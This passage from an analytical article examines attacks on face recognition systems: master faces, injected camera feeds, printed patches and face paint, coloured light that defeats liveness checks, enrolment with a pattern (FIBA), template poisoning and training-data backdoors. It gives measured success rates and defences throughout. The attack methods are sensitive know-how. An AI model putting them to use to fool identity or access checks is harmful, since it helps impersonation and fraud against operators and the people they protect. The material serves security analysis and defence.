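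At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, five master faces matched about 0.15% of people on Amazon's service, compared with 0.05% for five random faces. With 30 attempts, master faces matched 0.8% to 1.0% and random faces about 0.3%. Across the strict thresholds tested on Amazon's service and an open model, master faces matched 1.75 to 9.5 times as many people as random ones. Some of these ratios depend on very few matches. The lowest is based on 0.014% and 0.008% of 10,572 people, a difference of less than one person.

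This is still a poor attack against one chosen account, but it is more serious against a door that searches a gallery. On one of the two test sets, 30 master faces matched 0.153% of people at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, while 30 random faces matched 0.045%. If the comparisons are treated as independent, the chance of matching somebody in a gallery of 1,000 people would be 78% with the master faces and 36% with the random ones. Thirty attempts at a guarded door would attract attention. Paik and Hwang compared only digital pictures and did not attack a system in use.

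How an operator configures a model can matter more than which model they choose. In *Masterface Attacks*, Nazari (2026) searched for nine embeddings that together would match as many of the 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild as possible. With the CosFace model, the nine matched 47.2% of people under one configuration and 0.23% under another. The configurations differed in how the software aligned faces and in whether it rounded the threshold towards a stricter or a looser false match rate. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed near 99.6% throughout.

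Rounding could matter this much if the threshold comes from the test set's usual 3,000 pairs of different people, because a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 then depends on just three pairs. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, nine ordinary strangers would together match about 0.9% of people. The 47.2% result therefore suggests a system far more permissive than its nominal rate implies, and the 0.23% result suggests a stricter one. An operator should set the threshold on many more pairs, with the same alignment that the live system uses.

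Nazari found that even in the safest configuration, one embedding could match two to four randomly chosen people almost every time. This is because, if $m$ embeddings are at right angles to each other, the direction midway between them has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{m}$ with each. For four people that is 0.5, well above the thresholds of around 0.2 in Kim and colleagues' open models, so only a much higher threshold would prevent such matches.

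### Who can hand the system a file?

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker can submit a digital picture to the system with every pixel intact. Shapira and colleagues state this assumption and name remote customer checks and social media uploads as places where it holds. It does not hold at a border gate, where the operator owns the camera and its connection, and the traveller can present only a face. A perturbation of a few grey levels would have to survive printing, lighting and camera errors, so attackers at a camera use bolder printed or worn patterns. Even there, the reference photograph may be a weak point if the passport or visa office accepts uploaded files.

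Remote identity checks are far more exposed, because the camera belongs to the person being checked. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes software that replaces the physical camera and sends prepared pictures or a live face swap to the checking system. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) cites a demonstration by Carta and colleagues in which a modified Android phone fed an identity app recorded or synthetic video instead of the camera's picture.

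*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) refers to a widely reported case in which someone authorised a transfer of 25 million US dollars after a video call with a deepfake of a chief financial officer. The fraud deceived people, not a face recognition system, so it isn't evidence of how well automated checks withstand attacks. It does show that criminals will put effort into faking a video call when enough money is at stake.

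A recording or a good face swap needs no computed perturbation, because it shows the target's face and so the model produces an embedding close to the target's. An attacker who controls the camera feed and has a photograph of the target will usually find a face swap easier than optimising a perturbation against an unknown model. Computed changes are more useful when a picture has to look like one person to human viewers but match another in the system, as with the dating profiles.

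### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training process. At each step, the software looks for a perturbation that makes the model do badly on a picture and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the damage:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta;\theta)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, a measure of how badly the model separates people, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over training pictures. The inner search takes a lot of computation. Shapira and colleagues adapted the idea to their visible edits, using a quick, weak version of the attack during training. Each training run took four days on eight graphics processors, and they needed several runs to find good settings. Preparation took about nine more processor-days.

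For one of the models, recognition under moderate edits rose from 71% to 84% on one test set and from 60% to 65% on the other. Under the largest edits, it rose by 11 percentage points on the first set and by less than one point on the second. Accuracy on clean pictures did not fall, but that test used 372 pairs and a false match rate of 1 in 100, and the result might differ at a stricter threshold.

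Kim and colleagues tested four older adversarially trained models at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. All four rejected every synthetic face, but they accepted only 13% to 52% of genuine pairs. A fifth model, with a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations, accepted 84% of genuine pairs but also accepted 76% to 91% of the synthetic faces. The guarantee covers small changes to a given picture, so it does not apply to newly generated faces.

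Processing the picture before recognition takes much less computation. For the *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) computed perturbations on a substitute ArcFace model and used them to attack systems that other teams had submitted. The table gives attack success rates for three entries. The last row gives the equal error rate on clean pictures, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common.

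| Attack | Blur first | Restore the image first | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging, grid of black lines | 71% | 73% | 54% |
| Dodging, perturbation in patches | 41% | 28% | 41% |
| Dodging, perturbation computed at several scales | 14% | 21% | 41% |
| Impersonation, perturbation in patches | 20% | 14% | 47% |
| Impersonation, perturbation computed at several scales | 6% | 11% | 47% |
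| Equal error rate without attack | 4% | 13% | 39% |

Blurring won the contest overall, largely because that entry started from the most accurate model. The adversarially trained entry did so poorly on clean pictures that its result is weak evidence about adversarial training in general. The best of these attacks for dodging was a plain grid of black lines, which wasn't computed against any model. Computing pixel changes may therefore not be worth the effort for a dodger who doesn't mind being noticed.

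Blur removes fine patterns in the pixels, so it should do less against broader edits. Shapira and colleagues found that it does. Simple filters raised recognition by at most 6 points against their own edits, but by up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate, which also leaves fine noise in the picture. A diffusion model meant to clean the picture raised recognition by up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate and lowered it by up to 6 against their edits. The attacker in these tests didn't know about the filter. An attacker who did could include it in the optimisation.

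Another option is to detect altered pictures and reject them. The best detector in the 2025 challenge missed 0.2% of altered pictures and wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean ones. Another detector wrongly flagged only 0.4% of clean pictures but missed 9% of altered ones. A service with a million honest checks a day would have to recheck 35,000 people daily at a 3.5% false alarm rate.

Limits on queries would stop attacks that need thousands of scores from the target system. They would do less against Kim and colleagues' attack, which needs 100 comparisons. The target's limits don't apply to Paik and Hwang's attacker, who collects scores as a paying customer of the underlying service. A service could return only "accept" or "reject", though Kim and colleagues think this might conflict with European rules on explaining automated decisions. Both teams also suggest adding noise to the scores, but neither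 measured how much that would help. Kim and colleagues tested a model trained to work with a higher threshold, and between 2.5% and 15.5% of synthetic faces matched their targets, compared with at least 96% on two ordinary models.

For remote checks, it is at least as important to establish that the picture came from a real camera. European technical specifications for remote identity checks, CEN/TS 18099 and ETSI TS 119 461, emphasise detecting injected video. One possible sign of a real camera is the faint noise pattern that each sensor leaves in its pictures. In *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025), deepfake videos passed a simple liveness check for blinking and eye movement but failed a comparison with the noise pattern of the customer's own camera. The bank must know that camera beforehand, which is a problem when customers change phones.

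Another approach is to ask the person to make random gestures. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* tested this in 108 live sessions with two face-swapping programs and a virtual camera. Attack sessions tended to take longer to pass the check. But given one random attack session and one random honest session, response time alone would identify the attack only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A faster computer for the attacker or a slow but honest customer would make the sessions harder to tell apart.

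## Patterns worn at the camera or at enrolment

An attacker at an office door can change only what is in front of the lens, for example with patterned glasses, a sticker, face paint or a coloured lamp. They can't control the pixels precisely, and other people can see what they are doing. But a sticker can be as bold as the attacker likes, so the limit of a few grey levels per pixel no longer applies.

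### From the printer to the camera

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how a pattern degrades between its design on a computer and its input to the model. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and paper and silk hold ink differently. The camera then records the pattern at limited resolution, and the image varies with angle, distance and lighting.

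A worn pattern $p$ also covers only part of the picture. If $M$ is 1 where the pattern sits and 0 elsewhere, the model receives

$$x'=(1-M)\circ x+M\circ p$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the pictures pixel by pixel. Large changes can make up for the small area. In *Biometric Backdoors* (2019), Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic simulated glasses that cover 8.59% of the picture on average. If the score responded equally to every pixel, changing those pixels by 100 grey levels would move it about as much as changing the whole picture by 8.6 levels, which is close to the limits in the digital attacks. (This uses the straight-line approximation, which is rough for changes this large.)

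To cope with pose and light, attack programs run the same kind of optimisation as for pixel changes but average the score over many simulated conditions $t$, such as a turned head or a dim room. A dodger's program looks for

$$\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[s(t(x'))\big]$$

and an impersonator's program maximises the same average for the target's entry. Suppose that the threshold is 0.6. One pattern lowers the wearer's score to 0.1 in good light but leaves it at 0.8 in dim light and when the head is turned. Another gives 0.5 in all three conditions. The averages are 0.57 and 0.50, so the program prefers the second pattern, which works every time. Many programs also penalise unprintable colours and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

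Most researchers test these patterns on a handful of volunteers, and each team uses its own printer, room and camera. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) consider such tests too inconsistent to compare. In *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, they instead simulate pose and lighting on three-dimensional models of faces.

### Glasses, stickers, masks and paint

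In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues showed in *Accessorize to a Crime* that printed eyeglass frames could make a face recognition model mistake the wearer for someone else. Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* that those models recognised at most 143 people. The models scored each person on a fixed list, and the attack raised the target's score. Current models compare embeddings and are trained on images of tens of thousands of people. In a later test, the glasses attack failed against one of them, ArcFace. The attack's methods for keeping patterns smooth and printable still influenced later attacks.

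Zheng and colleagues stuck a printed rectangle of 13 by 5.8 centimetres on the foreheads of ten people and filmed them. In ArcFace, the wearers' average similarity to their own reference photographs fell from 0.92 to 0.31. When each wearer tried to pass as another participant, the average similarity to that person rose from 0.09 to 0.30. If a match threshold of 0.35 were applied to each person's average score, nine of the ten wearers would avoid being recognised as themselves, and four of the ten would pass as their target. At a threshold of 0.2, none would avoid recognition and nine would pass as their target.

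The conditions were easy, since the participants sat half a metre from a camera that moved by at most five degrees. Even so, opening the mouth raised one dodger's score from 0.50 to 0.65, because the program had allowed for only a neutral expression. The impersonation stickers raised the average similarity by only 0.08 to 0.12 on three models that the program had not used. Zheng and colleagues call the performance of such attacks "far from satisfactory", even when nobody tries to make the sticker inconspicuous.

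Dodging has since become more reliable. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues computed a grey forehead patch using only ArcFace's similarity scores. They first added it digitally to photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild and compared it with two simpler coverings. The table gives the share of people each model failed to match with their own photograph.

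| Covering on the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Picture of another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| Patch computed on ArcFace | 80.7% | 86.4% |

The computed pattern clearly affects ArcFace by more than covering skin. On the older FaceNet, a patch showing a stranger's forehead achieves most of the same effect, so the computed patch's success there is weaker evidence that the computed pattern transfers to that model.

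Ten people then wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames, depending on the light and the gallery, and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. These per-frame rates overstate how well the patch protects the wearer over a whole video. At a rate of 65%, a system would misidentify the wearer in all of ten independent frames only about 1% of the time. Consecutive frames resemble each other, so the real figure would be higher.

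The patch took about 10,000 queries. Kaznacheev and colleagues note that Microsoft's face service allows 20 requests a minute for free and 10 a second by default for paying customers. At those rates, the queries would take about eight hours on the free service or 17 minutes on the paid one, so a rate limit alone would not stop a patient attacker.

A face mask is less conspicuous than a forehead patch. *Face De-Identification* (2026) links mask-based attacks to the pandemic, which made face masks normal. Kaznacheev and colleagues cite a fabric mask with a computed pattern that reduced re-identification on security cameras to 3.34%. Nobody has shown that this mask would defeat the best algorithms in NIST's mask test, which still recognised most people in plain masks.

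In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tried to design a pattern that people could paint on themselves to avoid surveillance. They used stripes or chevrons with adjustable colours, widths and angles, and searched for one pattern that would work on every face. In simulation, with colours limited to a fixed set, a chevron pattern computed on FaceNet cut that model's recognition accuracy to 3.7%. IResNet50, a stronger model of the same general type, still reached 83%, and TransFace, which uses the newer transformer architecture, reached 71%. When any colour was allowed, the lowest accuracies for these two models fell to 53% and 36%.

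Borsukiewicz and colleagues also took 1,120 photographs of 20 people wearing three painted patterns. The paint worked less well than the simulations had predicted, although the simulations mostly ranked the patterns and models correctly. Attacks that researchers have tested only on digitally altered faces may also work less well when worn.

Other attackers put light on the face instead of ink. Wang and colleagues describe projected patterns, lamps that change the shading of a face, and infrared light, which some cameras record. People can't see infrared, so it goes unnoticed, but its effect depends heavily on the surroundings. A projector's flicker can also spoil the camera's image.

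### Coloured light on a printed photograph

The liveness check is the main obstacle for an impersonator who holds up a printed photograph of the target. Cao, Zhu and colleagues got past it by shining coloured light on the print (*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, 2024).

Their program searches for a colour that makes the liveness model classify the picture as live while keeping the picture's quality score adequate. The search is easy because a colour is only three numbers, and it needs only the model's yes-or-no output. Against the liveness model alone, and without simulated changes in angle or brightness, it took 34 queries on average. With those changes and the quality requirement, it took about 24,000. Cao and colleagues suggest that light from a lamp gives flat paper an impression of depth, one of the cues that liveness models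 use.

For the physical test, the researchers used a phone to photograph prints under coloured light and sent the photographs to the models. Without coloured light, the liveness model accepted 7% of the prints. With the best arrangement of lamp and camera, it accepted 96%, and 88% passed the liveness check, quality check and face match. The lamp and tripod cost less than $38. Some colours worked on many photographs, but overall success with three of these colours ranged from 24% to 87%, depending on the colour and the angles.

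Commercial products resisted much better. Two companies' liveness models accepted only 10.6% and 3.2% of 500 lit prints. One reason is that a product may require the area around the face to be visible, which exposes the edge of the paper. Another is that one of the products often rejected pictures for their unusual lighting. Cao and colleagues had too little access to optimise the colours and chose them at random, so a targeted attack might do better.

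Training the open liveness model on coloured pictures reduced the attack's overall success in simulation from 94% to 77%, but it also made the model worse at separating real faces from fakes in ordinary light. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model's score fell from 0.98 to 0.86.

Cao and colleagues argue that researchers care too much about whether people can see an attack. In their survey of 40 people who work in the industry, 78% considered visible attacks more harmful than faint pixel changes, and 98% considered them easier to carry out. All respondents named cheap equipment as a main factor in how threatening an attack is. Half reported that customers had already complained about visible attacks.

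The survey is small, and it measures respondents' opinions of attacks that Cao and colleagues described to them, including the team's own. Still, the basic point is convincing for an unattended door, where a cheap method that many people can copy is a bigger problem than a faint perturbation that only a specialist can produce.

The threat from these attacks is less convincing where someone is watching, because an attack there has to be hard to see as well as cheap. An officer at a border gate would see a hand-held photograph or a coloured lamp, and could tell a traveller to take off glasses, a hat, a mask or a sticker. That would leave only makeup and hidden or infrared light, and the booth's operator controls much of its lighting.

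At a street camera, by contrast, nobody can make passers-by remove what they are wearing. Someone who wears stripes to escape mass surveillance may not mind being stared at, but a wanted person probably would.

### Enrolling with a pattern

In all these attacks, the system goes back to normal when the attacker takes the pattern off. An attack on enrolment lasts longer because it changes the gallery entry $g$ that the system uses in every later comparison. It does not change the model's parameters $\theta$, so comparing the model file with a trusted copy would not reveal it.

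Chen and colleagues designed such an attack, called FIBA (Facial Identity Backdoor Attack). An insider, someone entitled to enrol, registers while wearing a printed pattern over the eye region. Other people who later wear the same pattern match the insider's record. Chen and colleagues imagine a student who re-enrols at a university wearing the pattern and sells copies of it.

The attack exploits the model's reliance on a few local features. The pattern covers some of these features and replaces them with the same ones on every face. Because both pictures contain the pattern, the attacker does not have to make one person look like another and can compute the pattern without photographs of the people who will wear it.

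The earlier calculation with ruined faces also applies to this attack, if $u$ now stands for the direction in which the pattern pulls each embedding. When the pattern turns an embedding by an angle $\varphi$, a stranger wearing the pattern has similarity $\sin^2\varphi$ to the insider's entry, and the insider's bare face has similarity $\cos\varphi$ to it. At a threshold of 0.35, both comparisons succeed for any angle between about 37 and 69 degrees, so the insider could go on using the door normally, with or without the pattern. Real embeddings are less regular than this, but the calculation shows why the attack need not lock anyone out.

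Chen and colleagues computed patterns on the small MobileFace model and tested them digitally on five other open models at that threshold. With good training photographs, between 92% and almost 100% of strangers wearing the pattern matched the insider, compared with less than 1% without it. With training photographs from other collections, the lowest result was 52%. When they tried the ordinary attack, in which the insider enrols with a bare face and only the stranger wears a pattern, success on the same models ranged from 0.2% to 85%. Altering the enrolment picture therefore makes the attack depend much less on knowing the model.

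For a physical test against commercial services, five volunteers enrolled wearing patterns and five others tried to match them, giving 25 pairs.

| Service | Successes with an uploaded enrolment picture | Successes with a photographed enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Face++ | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Alibaba | 15 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| Tencent | 6 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Huawei | 4 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

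The results differ much more between vendors than between the two ways of enrolling. Chen and colleagues suspect that Huawei and Tencent use more robust models or some form of detection.

They also attacked three face recognition devices with liveness checks, allowing each attacker up to three tries. The attack succeeded for 13, 25 and 5 of 25 pairs, respectively. (The paper gives the first result as 42%, but 13 of 25 is 52%.) When the attackers also wore an ordinary face mask, all 25 pairs succeeded on every device, presumably because the mask hid most of the remaining differences between attacker and insider. An attempt counted as a success only if the device identified the attacker as the insider whose pattern they wore, out of five people enrolled, so general confusion about masked faces can't easily explain the perfect score. However, the 25 pairs involve only ten people.

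FIBA needs an insider, and an insider often has simpler options, such as holding the door open. If the operator accepts uploaded photographs, the insider could submit an accomplice's portrait, but that would admit only one person and probably lock the insider out. A shared pattern is more useful to someone who wants to admit many people, including strangers.

Staff who supervise enrolment can prevent people from enrolling with a worn pattern by telling them to remove everything from their face. Staff should also take the photograph, since supervision achieves little if people can later replace their picture through an app. Chen and colleagues found that users were rarely supervised during enrolment or use. They recommend quality checks, liveness checks and patch-detection software at enrolment, and a second factor such as a PIN at the door. They also advise asking people to take off face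 masks before a check.

An operator who suspects an existing record can start by looking at the enrolment photograph, where the pattern is visible across the eyes. Recomputing the embedding from that photograph would not help, because the new embedding would contain the pattern too. The operator may also be able to detect the scheme from entry logs, since every accomplice enters under the insider's name.

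Changing the model is harder. Chen and colleagues retrained one to keep faces apart when the same perturbation appeared on all of them. At first, this reduced both the similarity between people wearing the pattern and the accuracy on ordinary faces. With further training, accuracy collapsed and the similarity rose again.

### Templates that update themselves

Faces change with age, beards and glasses, so some systems add new samples to a person's stored record, or template. Apple's Face ID, for instance, can add a sample after a successful match, or after a failed match if the user then promptly enters the passcode. An attacker who can get samples accepted can therefore alter the template without breaking into the device's storage.

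Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Poisoning adaptive biometric systems*, demonstrated this on a simple face verification system. Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013), in *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*, extended it to other ways of matching faces and to several templates per person. These attacks could also lock out the real owner, who would then have a reason to enrol again, which would undo the attack.

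Lovisotto and colleagues designed a stealthier version for neural networks. The attacker has one photograph of the victim and access to the camera, but no access to the stored template. The attacker wears a series of coloured glasses, choosing each pair so that the system accepts the picture as the victim even though its embedding lies partway towards the attacker's own. The system adds every accepted picture to the template, and eventually it accepts the attacker without glasses.

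How quickly this works depends on how the system compares a new picture with the stored samples. In a one-dimensional example, the embeddings of ten victim samples are at 0, the attacker's is at 1.4, and the system accepts anything within a distance of 1. If the system measures the distance to the average of the samples, the attacker has to move that average to at least 0.4. A new sample at the edge of the accepted range moves the average by 1/11, the next by 1/12, and so on, so the attacker needs six new samples. If the system measures the distance to the nearest sample, one new sample at 1 is enough, because the attacker is only 0.4 away from it.

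Lovisotto and colleagues tested 1,000 attacker-victim pairs and counted an attack as successful when the system accepted more than half of the attacker's bare-face pictures. The attempts include those that the system rejected.

| Model | Distance measured to | Success after 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | average sample | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| FaceNet | nearest sample | 40% | 93% | 95% |
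| VGG16 | average sample | 4% | 19% | 85% |
| VGG16 | nearest sample | 61% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | average sample | 2% | 20% | 97% |
| ResNet-50 | nearest sample | 38% | 95% | 96% |

The victim would notice little, because the system kept all the old samples and rejected the victim hardly more often than before. When the attacker had to design the glasses using a different model, the success rate after ten attempts fell to between 5% and 30%.

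These rates probably overstate the danger to a phone. Lovisotto and colleagues drew the glasses onto photographs and did not test a printed pair against a camera and a liveness check. They also set each threshold at the equal error rate, which produced false match rates of 0.9% to 3%, far above the one in a million that Apple claims for Face ID. In the straight-line example, halving the accepted distance raises the number of samples needed from six to more than 50 for the average rule, but only from one to two for the nearest-sample rule.

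Each accepted sample is itself a successful impersonation, so an attacker who only wants to get in once can stop after the first. Poisoning the template is worth the effort for an attacker who wants to return without the glasses.

A system can look for a series of updates that all pull in the same direction. If $c$ is the average of the template and $x_i$ is the embedding of a new sample, the direction of the update is $\Delta_i=c-x_i$. Lovisotto and colleagues flag a pair of consecutive updates when

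$$\frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_{i+1}}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_{i+1}\rVert}$$

is too high. Real changes can have a consistent direction too. On FaceNet, the check was wrong about 8% of the time overall, for genuine and malicious updates alike, and about 14% of the time when the genuine user had started wearing glasses. Wrongly refusing an update does limited harm, since the person can still get in and the template merely stays older.

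The check caught more than 99% of attacks at the second added sample. That is early enough for a system that compares with the average, because at that point the attacker's bare face was accepted less than 6% of the time. With the nearest-sample rule, 38% to 61% of attacks had already succeeded after one attempt, before the check had a second update to compare.

Asking for a PIN or password before every update, as Windows Hello does, protects the template starting with the first sample. This is less convenient for the user, and it fails if the attacker knows the PIN or password. An owner who suspects tampering can delete the template and enrol again, which removes both the attacker's samples and the owner's.

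## Training data that plants a hidden trigger

Someone who tampers with a model's training pictures can change its parameters without opening the model file, because the developer's own software sets the parameters from those pictures during training. The finished model gives the wrong output when a picture contains the trigger, which could be a small coloured patch, and otherwise works normally.

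At the door, a backdoor attack can look just like FIBA, in which an insider enrols wearing a printed pattern. But FIBA's attacker has to find a pattern that already triggers a strong reaction in a model that hasn't been tampered with. In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks the pattern and training makes the model react to it, so the trigger can be as plain as a sticky note.

### How training stores a trigger

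During training, developers usually attach an extra layer to the embedding model. It holds one direction $w_k$ for each person $k$ in the training data, and the software adjusts all the parameters so that each picture's embedding points towards the direction of the person named on its label. In ArcFace, a common method, the loss for a picture labelled $y$ is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\varphi_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\varphi_y+m)}+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{s\cos\varphi_j}}$$

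where $\varphi_j$ is the angle between the embedding and $w_j$, $s$ is a scaling factor, and $m$ is a margin that pushes the embedding closer to its own direction than it would need to be just to pick the right name.

The loss is small whenever $\varphi_y$ is small, regardless of which feature of the picture brought the embedding close to $w_y$. Suppose an attacker takes photographs of many people, adds the same patch to each and labels them all as training person 7. The model learns to react to the patch, because it predicts the label perfectly and the faces share no feature that does.

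Relatively few altered pictures can be enough to plant the trigger, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each of 400 altered pictures pushes the parameters one unit in a shared direction set by the patch and one unit in a random direction set by the particular face. The shared pushes add up to 400 units, while the random ones mostly cancel and leave about $\sqrt{400}=20$. The unaltered pictures keep training the model to tell faces apart, but they don't contain the patch, so they do little to undo its effect.

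In 2017, Xinyun Chen and colleagues planted hidden triggers, including glasses, in face recognition models (*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*). Adding about 50 pictures to the training data gave a success rate above 90%. The models picked a name from a fixed list of people, so the false label used in training was also the name the finished system would output.

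Modern systems don't use such a list, because the developer discards the extra layer after training. Person 7 has no entry in the office's gallery. A picture with the patch still produces an embedding near $w_7$, but probably no enrolled person's embedding is close to it. The wearer then matches neither their own entry nor anyone else's, so the backdoor alone only allows dodging.

The backdoor becomes useful for impersonation once an insider enrols with the trigger. The insider's gallery entry then lies near $w_7$ too, so anyone who carries the trigger matches it. Researchers call this an all-to-one backdoor. If the trigger turns every embedding completely towards $w_7$, the insider's face without the trigger no longer matches that entry, so the insider also has to carry the trigger to be recognised.

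### Contributing data or supplying the model

An attacker who only contributes data controls some of the pictures and perhaps their labels, but can't choose the model's design, watch the training or try again if the backdoor doesn't work. An attacker who trains and supplies the model can do all of this, and can check before delivery that the trigger works and that benign accuracy has not dropped. The operator then receives a model file that has always contained the backdoor, so there may be no clean copy to compare it with.

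An attacker who contributes training data also risks someone inspecting it, and hundreds of different faces under one person's name are easy to spot. The attacker could instead add the trigger only to pictures of person 7 and leave every label correct, but the model can then learn to recognise that person by their face and may rely less on the trigger. In one full system that Le Roux and colleagues tested, a small patch planted with correct labels raised the share of pairs of different people that matched only from 4.0% to 4.1%. With false labels, the share was 97.8%.

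Chen and colleagues, who designed FIBA, consider poisoning training data far from feasible, because attackers often know little about the system they want to fool and can't alter the training data of a finished model. This objection is strong if the attacker is an outsider targeting one particular system, but weaker if the attacker works for a company that sells face datasets or trained models, because many systems can end up using the same poisoned product. Le Roux and colleagues, several of whom work at the technology company Thales, assume a compromised supplier of this kind.

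### Three models to poison

The study, last revised in January 2026, combined two face detectors, two liveness models and five embedding models into 20 complete systems and tested 15 attack cases. In each test, only one component had a backdoor. The test pictures showed 256 people and formed about 2.1 million pairs in which each picture showed a different person. The main triggers were a small patch of random pixels and a wave pattern laid over the whole face.

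When the team tested embedding models in isolation, all-to-one backdoors with false labels succeeded on 100% or nearly 100% of pairs for all five designs, and the attacker needed only to supply training data.

MobileFaceNet did slightly worse on ordinary faces when backdoored, although the team reports that the backdoors did not harm performance on them. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the clean version missed 15% of genuine matches, and the four versions trained on falsely labelled pictures missed 18% to 20%. GhostFaceNet's miss rate fell from 31% to about 25%, perhaps because the backdoored versions had received extra training. In either case, an operator who has only the backdoored version would not know what miss rate to expect.

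The attack would be much more dangerous if it didn't need the insider. A master-face backdoor is meant to remove that need by making a person with the trigger match many ordinary gallery entries, but it largely failed. Its highest success rate was 15.2%, on a difficult test set that compares frontal pictures with profiles, where the model also got about 7% of ordinary pairs wrong. The same model's success rate on Labeled Faces in the Wild was only 0.9%.

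Much of the failure comes from the same geometry that limits ordinary master faces. If 100 entries are at right angles to each other, no embedding can have a similarity above 0.1 with all of them. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) had already pursued the same goal. A network that takes in two pictures and learns its own yes-or-no answer could learn to output "yes" whenever a trigger is present, but a fixed cosine formula cannot learn such a rule.

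Tested on their own, backdoored liveness models accepted between 99.9% and 100% of fakes that carried the trigger. An attacker who exploits this backdoor may not need an insider. They could hold up a printed photograph of an employee with the trigger added, and if the liveness model accepted it, an embedding model with no backdoor would correctly recognise the employee.

The study's figures for full systems don't measure this threat directly, because they count matches between different people who both carry the trigger. The share of fakes that passed the liveness check in a full system is more informative. With AENet, one of the two liveness models, 98% of fakes with the wave trigger passed, as did 87% with glasses and 43% with the small patch, compared with 14% to 21% of fakes without a trigger. A fourth trigger had worked perfectly in isolation, but only 7% of fakes carrying it passed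 in the full system, probably because alignment damaged the pattern.

*Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks on the detector, the component that finds faces. In a face generation attack, the trigger makes the detector report a face where there is only a printed pattern. In a landmark shift attack, the trigger sits on a real face and makes the detector put the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time in their best settings.

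A backdoored detector can let one person pass as another even when the embedding model has not been tampered with. With an invented face, the detector passes the printed pattern itself to the embedding model. The insider and the attacker have therefore submitted nearly the same picture, so their embeddings match. With shifted landmarks, alignment tilts every face in a way that was absent from the embedding model's training data, and the tilted faces get similar embeddings, much as badly damaged pictures do.

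### What survives in a whole system

Le Roux and colleagues' measure for a complete attack, the product of the shares detected, past the liveness check and falsely matched, is called the survival rate. For the small patch and a backdoored embedding model, the averages over the systems they tested give

$$0.992\times0.203\times0.976\approx0.197$$

or 19.7%. The backdoor itself still works almost every time, but four in five attempts never reach it. The people in these pictures were real, and the two liveness models accepted about 96% and 85% of such faces without a trigger. The patch made real people look fake.

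Patch-shaped patterns aimed at the embedding model had an average survival rate of at most 24.3%, compared with nearly 100% for the best of them in isolation. An attacker with five tries would get in about 67% of the time if the attempts were independent, but they probably aren't, since a liveness model that rejects a sticker once is likely to reject it again.

The calculation also covers only the attacker's visit. If the insider has to pass the same detector and liveness check at enrolment, the chance that the insider and the attacker both succeed on their first attempt is about 4%. But an insider can usually try again, and some operators accept an uploaded photograph.

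The table gives survival rates for systems that share a detector design and an embedding model, MobileFaceNet, but use different liveness models. Where the team tried two trigger strengths, the figures are for the stronger one.

| Component with the backdoor | Trigger | Survival with AENet | Survival with MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, shifted landmarks | Patch | 29.4% | 0.6% |
| Detector, shifted landmarks | Wave | 93.4% | 0.9% |
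| Detector, invented face | Patch | 32.5% | 1.9% |
| Detector, invented face | Wave | 71.8% | 73.5% |
| Liveness check | Patch | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 52.5% | 40.3% |
| Liveness check | Wave | 82.5% | 79.9% |
| Embedding model | Patch | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| Embedding model | Wave | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| None (FIBA) | Printed pattern | 23.6% | 26.0% |

The most successful attack in the table, at 93.4%, almost always fails when the operator uses the other liveness model, which rejects nearly all the tilted faces. Le Roux and colleagues conclude that one backdoor is enough to hijack a system. Their results support this for some combinations, but a backdoor in one component could easily fail if the attacker doesn't know what the other components are.

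The wave does best overall, but the team added it to the pictures digitally, and nobody can wear a pattern that covers the whole face evenly. Its results are therefore relevant to someone who can submit image files. A person at a camera would have to rely on something like the patch.

The FIBA row also makes it unclear how much the backdoor contributes, because FIBA needs no backdoor yet survives slightly more often than the patch. The next table compares how often clean and backdoored embedding models matched two different people when both carried the pattern. All these systems used the MobileNetV2 liveness model.

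| Pattern on both faces | MobileFaceNet, clean | MobileFaceNet, backdoored | IRSE50, clean | IRSE50, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 2.9% | 98.2% | 0.5% | 97.3% |
| Wave | 90.3% | 96.6% | 21.1% | 49.5% |
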